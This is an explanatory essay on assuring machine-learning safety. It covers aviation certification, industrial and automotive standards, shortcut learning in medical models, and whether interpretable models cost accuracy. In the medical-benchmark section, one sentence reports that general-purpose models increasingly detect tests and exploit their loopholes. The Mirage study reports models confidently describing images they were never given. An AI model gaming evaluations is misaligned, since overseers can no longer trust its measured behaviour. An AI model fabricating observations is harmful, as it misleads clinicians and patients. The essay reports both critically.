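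EASA continued this work on 10 November 2025 by publishing a formal rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The trade publisher Avionics and Testing Innovations reported that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. The proposal is deliberately general, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA (2026) did not include the second proposal when it listed its recent work for a conference of aviation authorities that September.

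EASA published the other document, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, on 3 June 2026 and opened it for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. EASA's (2026) announcement does not mention the ban on levels A and B, so it gives no reason to think EASA has lifted the ban.

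EASA may become more flexible about assurance levels in general. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes an idea called net safety benefit. If an AI system demonstrably made flying safer overall, its required assurance level could fall by one grade, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would relax the strict position in Issue 02. Supporters could argue that a warning system with occasional faults may still prevent more accidents than it causes. But developers would have to estimate how many accidents it prevents, and those estimates are uncertain too. The idea is part of a draft, and EASA may change it after consultation.

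Even where EASA allows machine learning, developers may not know how to meet its objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

### The American approach and the shared standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a small neural network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a level D function, since the pilots can ignore a bad recommendation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing rules.

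This case is probably also easier than the landing camera because Collins already had an algorithm that calculates the altitude. Engineers could in principle run it on any input and compare the answers. Nobody has an algorithm that gives the correct position of the runway in every possible image.

Manufacturers want one standard that both regulators accept, because otherwise they may have to certify the same system twice. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing one together, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025 draft). According to the committee's slides on the draft, the first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

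For ground-based air traffic systems, the draft covers software assurance level 2, which EASA initially excludes, so a developer could follow the standard completely and still fail to get European approval.

The FAA worries that the standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants developers to measure properties of the deployed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This objection seems reasonable, because a careful process makes mistakes less likely, but the particular weights used on the aircraft may still be bad even if the developers followed every step.

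The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In its annual report for 2025, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development.

### Is leftover opacity acceptable?

EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet all its objectives. They may then reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as by adding a runtime monitor that checks the network's output and switches to a conventional backup. In some cases the crew could switch the network off. These measures can make up for gaps in explainability or learning assurance, but they can't replace the safety assessment.

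The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view and considers black-box systems unsuitable. One argument for this view is that pilots have to deal with whatever the designers did not foresee. If the landing system disconnects at 150 feet, the crew has to take over in a situation it did not create and may not understand. A monitor also needs an independent way to detect wrong outputs. It can easily reject a command to descend too steeply, but it needs another source of position to reject a runway position that is 30 metres off.

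EASA's position is stronger where an independent source is available to check the network's output. If a radio landing aid independently gives the aircraft's position, the system can compare it with the network's estimate and abandon the approach when they disagree. The pilots then need to know that they must go around, and they can learn later why the network was wrong. A general ban on opaque models would also rule out the altitude adviser, whose mistakes mostly waste fuel. The pilots' objection is strongest for functions that have no independent check and leave no time to recover, and Issue 02 already excludes networks from those functions where a failure would put them at level A or B.

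### Factories, roads and nuclear plants

Many other industries build on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as the one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The highest of its four safety integrity levels allows a system in continuous use less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The standard advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

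In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. A small decision tree could fall into the first class, since engineers can read every branch. The report is guidance and does not by itself authorize any use of AI.

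Carmakers grade hazards under ISO 26262 by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could control it. An automated car with nobody at the wheel has no driver to control the hazard, so the same fault may need a higher grade than in an ordinary car. A related standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for instance when a white lorry is misclassified as sky in the image from a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI and calls for developers to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

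UN rules on automated driving concentrate on how the vehicle behaves. Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, prohibits the system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The benchmark for "preventable" is the performance of a competent and careful human driver. This limit has to be much less demanding than "no collisions", since no braking system can avoid hitting a car that swerves in two metres ahead.

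Testing can achieve more on the road than in the air, because human drivers set a lower standard. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below one per 100 million. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take two years to do this. Developers would still have to show that those miles included enough snow, roadworks and night driving, and that later software updates had not made the cars less safe.

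A nuclear plant's reactor shutdown system may go years without being needed, so engineers limit how often it may fail when needed rather than how often it may fail per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, which is feasible in simulation. Nuclear standards also favour simple software that always responds to the same input in the same way, and a backup of a different design. Large neural networks can respond this consistently, but they are hard to describe as simple.

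### What makes a setting demand a bound

In many of these cases, the main concern is whether a person has time to intervene. An airliner close to landing covers about 70 metres a second, so if a pilot needs three seconds to read an explanation and respond, the aircraft travels more than 200 metres in that time. When a person can't intervene in time to prevent harm, the limit must be in place before the machine produces its output.

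The harm must also be serious enough to justify the cost, and hard to undo. A lender that discovers a mistake can reconsider the loan and compensate the applicant, but an airline can't reverse a crash. For the same reason, good average performance is not enough. A landing system that is more accurate than a pilot on 99,999 approaches may still be unacceptable if it crashes on the next one.

Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how much the machines are used. At one failure per 100,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have 30 failures a year. At one per billion hours, it would have one in about 330 years. Copies of the same model can also fail together. If one human pilot misjudges an unusual runway, the next may not, but 1,000 copies of a network will make the same mistake whenever they receive the same image.

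Engineers may not always find a useful bound. For an insulin pump, they can set a maximum dose and block anything above it. They would also like to prove that a self-driving car never overlooks a pedestrian, but they would first need a precise definition of which images contain one. They can limit the car's speed and make it keep its distance from anything its sensors detect, but these limits do not protect someone the sensors or the network missed.

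In some settings, people need an explanation of what a machine did as well as a limit on what it can do. After a crash, investigators have to learn why the aircraft descended, although the passengers needed only a system that prevented the descent. The limit may have failed because of a faulty sensor, a missing type of training image or a mistake in the hazard analysis, and each requires a different repair in the rest of the fleet.

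## How can an opaque model score well in tests and still be dangerous?

Developers usually test a model on records that they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has only memorised its examples, but not whether it has learned the right thing from them. Suppose clinic 7, which supplied some of the insulin network's records, mainly treats people whose bodies respond weakly to insulin. Its specialists therefore prescribe about four units more than other clinics for the same meal and blood sugar. A network that adds four units whenever it receives the code for clinic 7 makes smaller errors on these records than one that ignores the code, so the training algorithm adjusts the weights to add those units. The algorithm can't distinguish a medical reason for a dose from a coincidence that predicts it.

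The test records come from the same clinics as the training records. Code 7 goes with higher doses there too, so the network scores well, and it would score worse without the code. Then clinic 7 begins to treat everybody in its district. The network still adds four units for code 7, so a patient who needs four gets eight.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model relies on a pattern that gives the right answer in the available data but won't hold in use. A reviewer who saw "plus four units for clinic 7" in a written formula would question it, but can't find that rule by reading the network. A good test score also gives nobody a reason to search for it.

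### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Such comparisons usually use the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted factors, reached 0.77. On another, the networks led by about 0.02.

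A less accurate method in the same project produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew this was wrong, but it described the data correctly. Hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered these patients' risk.

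The test score could not reveal this problem because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A model that classified them as low-risk therefore scored better than one that classified them as high-risk. The test measured how well a model predicted deaths under the usual treatment, but the doctors needed to know who would die without that treatment.

The researchers were certain that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, since the networks had trained on the same data. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression despite its lower score. It also treated asthma as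 protective, but they could see and change its weight for asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained a model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the rest. The model calculates risk as a sum:

log-odds of death = baseline + one term for each factor + terms for a few pairs of factors

Doctors can view each term in the model as a graph. For example, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise a 10% risk to about 23%. The model's AUC was 0.857, the highest of the models compared on this data set, but it had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. The researchers could delete the asthma graph or redraw it.

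Other graphs revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, possibly because these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate showed a fault in the data. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the hospitals had entered every normal or unmeasured heart rate as zero.

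### X-rays from different hospitals

The shortcuts a model might use are harder to guess when the input is an image. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied neural networks that look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used about 158,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH.

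A network that trains on X-rays from both places can therefore gain a lot by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.86. Networks that the researchers trained to identify the hospital were right more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai, but only 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana, where recognising those two hospitals was no help.

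Differences between the patients could also explain part of this drop. But when the researchers changed the training data so that one hospital had ten times the pneumonia rate of the other, the network's score rose at those two hospitals and not in Indiana.

### An alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to many US hospitals, offers a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built the first version as a logistic regression from 405,000 patient encounters. People could have understood a model of this kind, but it was proprietary. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) reports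 a claimed AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was only 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

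Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers explained in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had relied on billing codes, and that the two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on which scores were counted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients. When the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than chance, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers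 suspect that the model was responding to tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis. A model that does this can be right about many patients without giving their doctors any new information.

The same hospital paused the model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests distribution shift as a possible cause, since the model was developed before COVID-19 and the hospital's patients had changed. But it also notes that many patients with COVID-19 were gravely ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been accurate.

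Epic released a second version in 2022. It adopted the current international definition of sepsis, as *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported, and replaced the logistic regression with a model that combines many small decision trees. Hospitals can also adjust it using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Using only scores from before doctors first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, so it appears to depend much less on the doctors than the old one did.

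The model still raises many false alarms. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The setting needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If the Michigan hospital had used Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases, perhaps far fewer.

### Medical questions without the image

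General-purpose models that accept both text and images now do well on medical exam questions. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) tested models on questions that pair a short case description with an image such as an X-ray, and then removed the image. Without the images, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from the journal *JAMA*. Answering without the image could be legitimate, because a detailed description sometimes points to the diagnosis by itself, but it makes a score of 86.6% weak evidence that the model can read an X-ray.

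The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five possible answers, so random guessing would get 20%. They also shuffled the answers, or replaced the wrong ones with answers to unrelated questions. GPT-5 scored as follows:

| Version of the questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
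| Answers in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong answers replaced | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, the model scored almost twice as high as chance on the original questions, but only at chance once the familiar wrong answers were replaced. The set of answers must have given it a clue, perhaps because it had seen the published questions during training. With the image, the new wrong answers made the questions easier, as expected, and the new order did not lower the model's score.

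In another test, the researchers replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that fitted a different answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The new images may have been harder to read, which would explain some of the drop.

The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, because it often refused to answer. In a clinic, refusing would be the safest response to a missing image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that newer models seldom refuse. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were asked about images they had not received. On average, each model confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the kind of instructions that testers commonly add, the rate for most models was 90% to 100%. When Gemini 3 Pro had to give a diagnosis, it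 often named urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. If a photograph of a mole fails to upload, the patient could receive a diagnosis of skin cancer with no sign that the photograph was missing.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark (a standard set of test questions), without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It would rank first by score, even though it cannot process images and no hospital would let it read X-rays.

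These commercial models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better. But similar clues still helped models in tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*MedQA-MM*, September 2026). Across 13 setups of openly available models, average accuracy was 62.6% with the image and 54.0% without it. Given only the answer options, with no question or image, the models still scored 29.7%. One clue was length, because the correct answer was sometimes clearly the longest. After the researchers evened out the lengths in 306 questions, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. They caution that these results don't show that models never use the images.

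Careful design can reduce such clues but may not remove them all. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about brain scans, has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and spreads the correct choices evenly across the answer positions. Answering from the text alone still scores 49.4%, compared with 39.5% by chance. Clinicians who tried 100 of the questions averaged 48.9%.

Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A model that behaves differently in a test can pass even if the test questions contain no clues.

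### Which part of the harm comes from opacity

The asthma pattern in the pneumonia models came from the data, not from opacity, and the readable rules, the logistic regression and the 2015 model all learned it. Distribution shift also harms readable models. Suppose a hospital replaces its blood sugar meters with ones that report milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre. A reading of 10 becomes 180, and the simple insulin formula, which gives one unit for every 2 points above 6, now recommends 87 units for the blood sugar alone.

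Anyone who checks the formula's arithmetic will find the 180 within minutes, and the hospital can then convert the meter's readings. A neural network given the same reading might recommend 15 units, which is wrong but not absurd, so the staff may not notice. If they do, they can't follow the calculation back to the meter.

Repairs to an opaque model are also less certain to work. To remove the asthma pattern from the 2015 model, the researchers could edit one graph and see that the others had not changed. With a neural network, they would have to remove asthma from the inputs and retrain it. But wheezing was also among the 46 inputs, and the network could use it as a proxy for asthma. The researchers would have to test the new network to learn whether the repair had worked, and would still not know whether it had other faults.

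Readable models give this advantage only if somebody reads them and knows enough to object. A programmer with no medical training might have accepted the asthma rule. Large models are also harder to check. Caruana and colleagues built a second model of the same type, with 3,956 inputs, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. It had more than 4,000 terms, too many to go through in their paper, so they showed the six most important for each of three patients. A dangerous term could easily go unnoticed in a model of that size.

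### What testers can find from outside

In a talk about the pneumonia study, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients that reached an AUC of 0.95. He argued that hospitals should not use it until a human expert could understand and edit it.

However, researchers found most of the faults above without examining a model's internal workings. Zech and colleagues used X-rays from another hospital. The Michigan researchers needed only the sepsis model's past scores and the times when doctors had ordered tests, and Gu and colleagues only changed the questions. Caruana's rule would also favour the sepsis model that performed worse. Experts could have understood and edited Epic's logistic regression if Epic had published it, but the more complex version that replaced it did better at all four health systems.

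External testing can still miss the danger in the asthma pattern. If other hospitals also send patients with asthma to intensive care, the pattern holds there too, and the model will pass an external test for the same reason it passed the first one. A randomised trial could reveal the harm, but only after some of these patients had been sent home because of the model's predictions.

Testers could take a patient's record, change "asthma" from no to yes, and see whether the predicted risk falls. With 46 inputs, they could test changing each one, and even all 1,035 pairs. But an X-ray may have millions of pixels, and a cue such as a hospital's imaging style is spread over many of them, so testers have to suspect a specific cue before they can test for it.

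Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a general version of this limit. Their argument can be applied to the insulin network. Imagine a copy of it that differs in one respect:

copy's dose = original dose + 6 × v

Here v is 1 if the reading comes from a new type of sensor and 0 otherwise. If no test records come from the new sensor, both networks recommend the same dose for every record, so their accuracy and every other statistic calculated from those doses must be identical. When the hospital buys the new sensors, the copy starts recommending six units too many for everyone.

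The proof shows that such pairs of models can exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that typical models have this kind of fault. They conclude that ruling out such faults before use requires access to the model's internals. That is true for testers who are limited to records like the ones they already have. A tester who can enter invented records will find the extra six units as soon as she sets v to 1, but only if she thinks to test the sensor.

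External tests also help only if hospitals act on them. Wong, Otles and colleagues published their results on the first version of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, and Epic released the second version in 2022. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

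## Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Epic's second sepsis model was more complex and more accurate than its first. Epic made other changes at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the extra complexity. Many people in machine learning expect more complex models to be more accurate in general, and accept opaque models to get good predictions.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She starts with structured data, or tables in which each column is meaningful by itself, such as a person's age or number of missed payments. She reports that when the columns are well prepared, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a short list of rules. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites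 a finding that the statistician David Hand made more than 15 years earlier: simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

Rudin then argues that the usual comparisons are unfair to readable models, because they fix the data and change only the algorithm. In practice, developers use their results to find and correct mistakes in the data, then train again. This is easier with a model they can read. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from records that included repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and dropping false assumptions. Its most accurate models used only a few meaningful factors.

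A model with fewer inputs also gives people fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance that a form has no mistake is about 27% (0.99^130). With three inputs it would be 97%.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid an opaque model whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. But a company selling an opaque model has little reason to look for an interpretable alternative. Her weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem, so they would have to try some. Neither proposal would ban an opaque model that is more accurate than the interpretable alternatives, so their effect depends on how often opaque models are more accurate.

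### Scores, rules and curves

A points score adds up a few whole numbers. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It takes away a point for being 40 or older. The total corresponds to a risk:

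| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets two points and a risk of 73.1%. He can check this in his head and see that the score would put him at 50% if he were 25.

The score looks handmade, but an algorithm chose its factors and points. It searched for whole numbers from −10 to 10 that minimise

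prediction loss on the training records + λ × number of factors used

where λ is the price of each extra factor. This is a hard search, because even ten factors with 21 possible values each give about 17 trillion combinations. Developers can instead round the weights of a logistic regression, but Rudin warns that this tends to produce less accurate scores.

A rule list is even shorter. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first condition that fits. These are the recidivism rules from the first section, which Rudin compares with COMPAS:

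| Step | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male, aged 18 to 20 | Arrest within two years |
| 2 | Aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 3 | More than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 4 | Everyone else | No arrest |

The rule list comes from an algorithm called CORELS. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to find the best possible list. CORELS starts with a set of conditions and builds lists by adding one condition at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the best result that any completion could achieve. If that result is worse than that of the best complete list so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list without examining any of its extensions. Once no candidates remain, the best list found is provably optimal.

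This proof shows only that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data, by a measure that combines errors with a penalty for length. Another list or another kind of model might still do better on new people.

A generalised additive model, such as the 2015 pneumonia model, replaces points and rules with curves:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here b is a baseline, x₁ to xₖ are the factors, and each f is a curve that shows how much one factor adds or subtracts. The insulin formula is a simple case in which both curves are straight lines. With training, the blood sugar curve might instead become flat up to 7 and steep above 12, and a doctor could judge from the graph whether that makes sense. To explain one dose, she reads a value off each curve and adds them to the baseline.

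Developers now often use the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a version from Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that the EBM's explanations of individual predictions are exact because its output is just the sum of the contributions.

A plain sum can't represent one factor changing the effect of another. If exercise halves the insulin a meal requires, a 40-gram meal needs two units instead of four, and an 80-gram meal needs four instead of eight, so no single number for exercise is right for both meals. Developers can add a term for the pair and display it as a coloured grid, but a term for four or five factors doesn't fit on any graph. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on data dominated by such high-order interactions.

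### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin also has a mathematical reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. It concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as all the models f in some class that satisfy

L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ

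where L is the loss on the training data and θ is a small margin. If the best model is wrong about 20% of the records and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about at most 21%.

When the set is large, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose the set contains 1% of all models in the class, and 500 models in the class are simple enough to read. If those 500 were scattered at random through the class, the chance that the set contained none of them would be 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. If the set contained only one model in a million, the chance that it contained any of them would be about 0.05%.

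Semenova and colleagues prove a version of this, but they acknowledge that nobody would choose simple models at random. Another of their theorems replaces random choice with two assumptions: that a small change to a model changes its loss only a little, and that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it. The set must then contain simple models, and a larger set guarantees more of them. The proof is sound, but the second assumption is usually hard to check and already includes much of what a developer wants to find out.

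The rest of the evidence is observational. On 38 public datasets, Semenova and colleagues sampled decision trees to estimate the size of the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Where the set was relatively large, five common algorithms scored within about five percentage points of each other, and the simpler ones also kept their accuracy on new data. As a quick check, a developer can run several standard methods first. If they all score about the same, it is probably worth searching for a readable model.

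But "large" here meant that the set contained roughly one in 10³⁹ possible trees. A random selection of simple models would almost certainly include none from a set that small. Simple models must therefore be unusually common among the accurate ones. The data support this, but the random-scatter theorem cannot explain it.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, suggest why this happens so often with data about people. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again may depend on whether he finds a job, which is partly luck and is not in his file. Such luck makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong about 10% of records and a fifth of the outcomes then flip at random, its error rate rises to 26%, and the variance of its errors rises from 0.09 to 0.19. A complex model can easily fit these accidents as if they were patterns and then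 do badly on new records. Developers who see this happen move to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models are nearly as accurate as the best one.

The researchers prove that several kinds of noise increase the variance. They support the claim about simpler classes with a proof for decision trees, under certain assumptions, and experiments on 19 datasets. Their argument also suggests expecting the opposite result when chance has little effect on the outcome, as with whether a clear photograph shows a runway. A complex model can keep improving on that task.

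Having many equally good models also creates a problem, because they can disagree about the same person. Two models that are each right about 66% of defendants could disagree about as many as 68% of them. Rudin considers the variety an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But a defendant who would be released under one model and detained under the other may object that the outcome depends on which one the experts chose.

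### What the comparisons found

On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS rule lists predicted correctly for about 66.5% of people on average, and COMPAS for about 66.0%. Racial disparities were also similar, so making the model readable did not remove them. Experts designed the COMPAS score, so matching it is weak evidence about modern machine learning. Angelino and colleagues found stronger evidence when their rule lists also matched random forests, which combine many decision trees. All these models are wrong about a third of the time, and perhaps no model could do much better with the same records.

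In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted defaults as well as opaque ones, and that an additive model won a prize. However, she gives no scores, and she helped build that model.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six types of model on 24 real datasets and 16 artificial ones. On the real data, LightGBM, an opaque model that adds up many decision trees, had an average AUC of 0.9094, and the EBM had 0.9080. LightGBM would therefore correctly rank about 14 more pairs than the EBM out of 10,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case. On the artificial data, the EBM came first. Two models that were more compact did worse, by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points on average, so the loss in performance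 from using an interpretable model depends partly on how compact it has to be.

The EBM also did well in a study of heart disease screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026). It scored 0.8430, and the best opaque model scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat scores within 0.005 of each other as equivalent. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the opaque model took 19 minutes.

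TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, is less favourable. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), its organisers selected them from 1,053 candidates to represent real-world tables. TabArena uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and fixes a standard random forest at 1000. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it about 91% of the time, as *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains. These results come from a leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025):

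| Model | Elo rating | Average room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network (several versions combined) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (several versions combined) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM (several versions combined) | 1292 | 14.4% |
| EBM (one tuned version) | 1236 | 15.0% |

The combined EBM is rated 277 points below the neural network, so the network should beat it about 83% of the time. But the rating depends only on which model wins, not on the margin. An EBM that lost on every dataset by 0.001 would be rated as low as one that lost by 0.1. This may be why the EBM looks so much worse here than in the comparison on 24 datasets.

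The last column shows how much lower the error of each dataset's best method was than the EBM's, on average. If the EBM's error rate were 10%, a 14.4% reduction would lower it to about 8.6%. That difference is modest for one applicant, but a lender with a million applications would make about 14,000 fewer mistakes.

Opaque models have improved since then, mostly because of tabular foundation models. Developers typically train these large transformers on huge numbers of artificial tables. A user then supplies a real table with known outcomes and a new row, and the model predicts that row's outcome without further training. The model has no curves to plot, and each prediction can depend on every row in the table as well as on the model's weights.

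*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that all of TabArena's top ten are now either tabular foundation models or heavily optimised systems that choose and combine models automatically. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports standings for 99 methods, in which the model Kumo-Tabular has a rating of 1957 and TabPFN-3.5 has 1859. Kumo-Tabular's rating is 665 points above the EBM's 2025 rating, which would mean Kumo-Tabular beats the EBM about 98% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because the two ratings come from different sets of competitors.

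These newer models don't have a clear advantage everywhere. In the heart disease study, the best opaque model was a tabular foundation model, TabICL, and it led by only 0.001. That fits the idea that noisy data about people leave little for a complex model to find. But for tabular data in general, developers can no longer assume that the accuracy gap is negligible, so they have to measure it on their own data.

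Developers should also try more than one interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the EBM ranked first and simple linear models were near the bottom, so a developer who tried only a linear model would overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. For yes-or-no predictions, the EBM had a slight lead, but most methods performed similarly, and the researchers couldn't predict from a dataset's characteristics which would do best. Methods designed to produce very short models took significantly longer to train.

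### Where readable models fall behind

An additive model can have too many curves to read, as the hospital readmissions model did. Factors that rise and fall together make the curves even harder to interpret, because training can split their effect between them in many ways without changing the predictions much.

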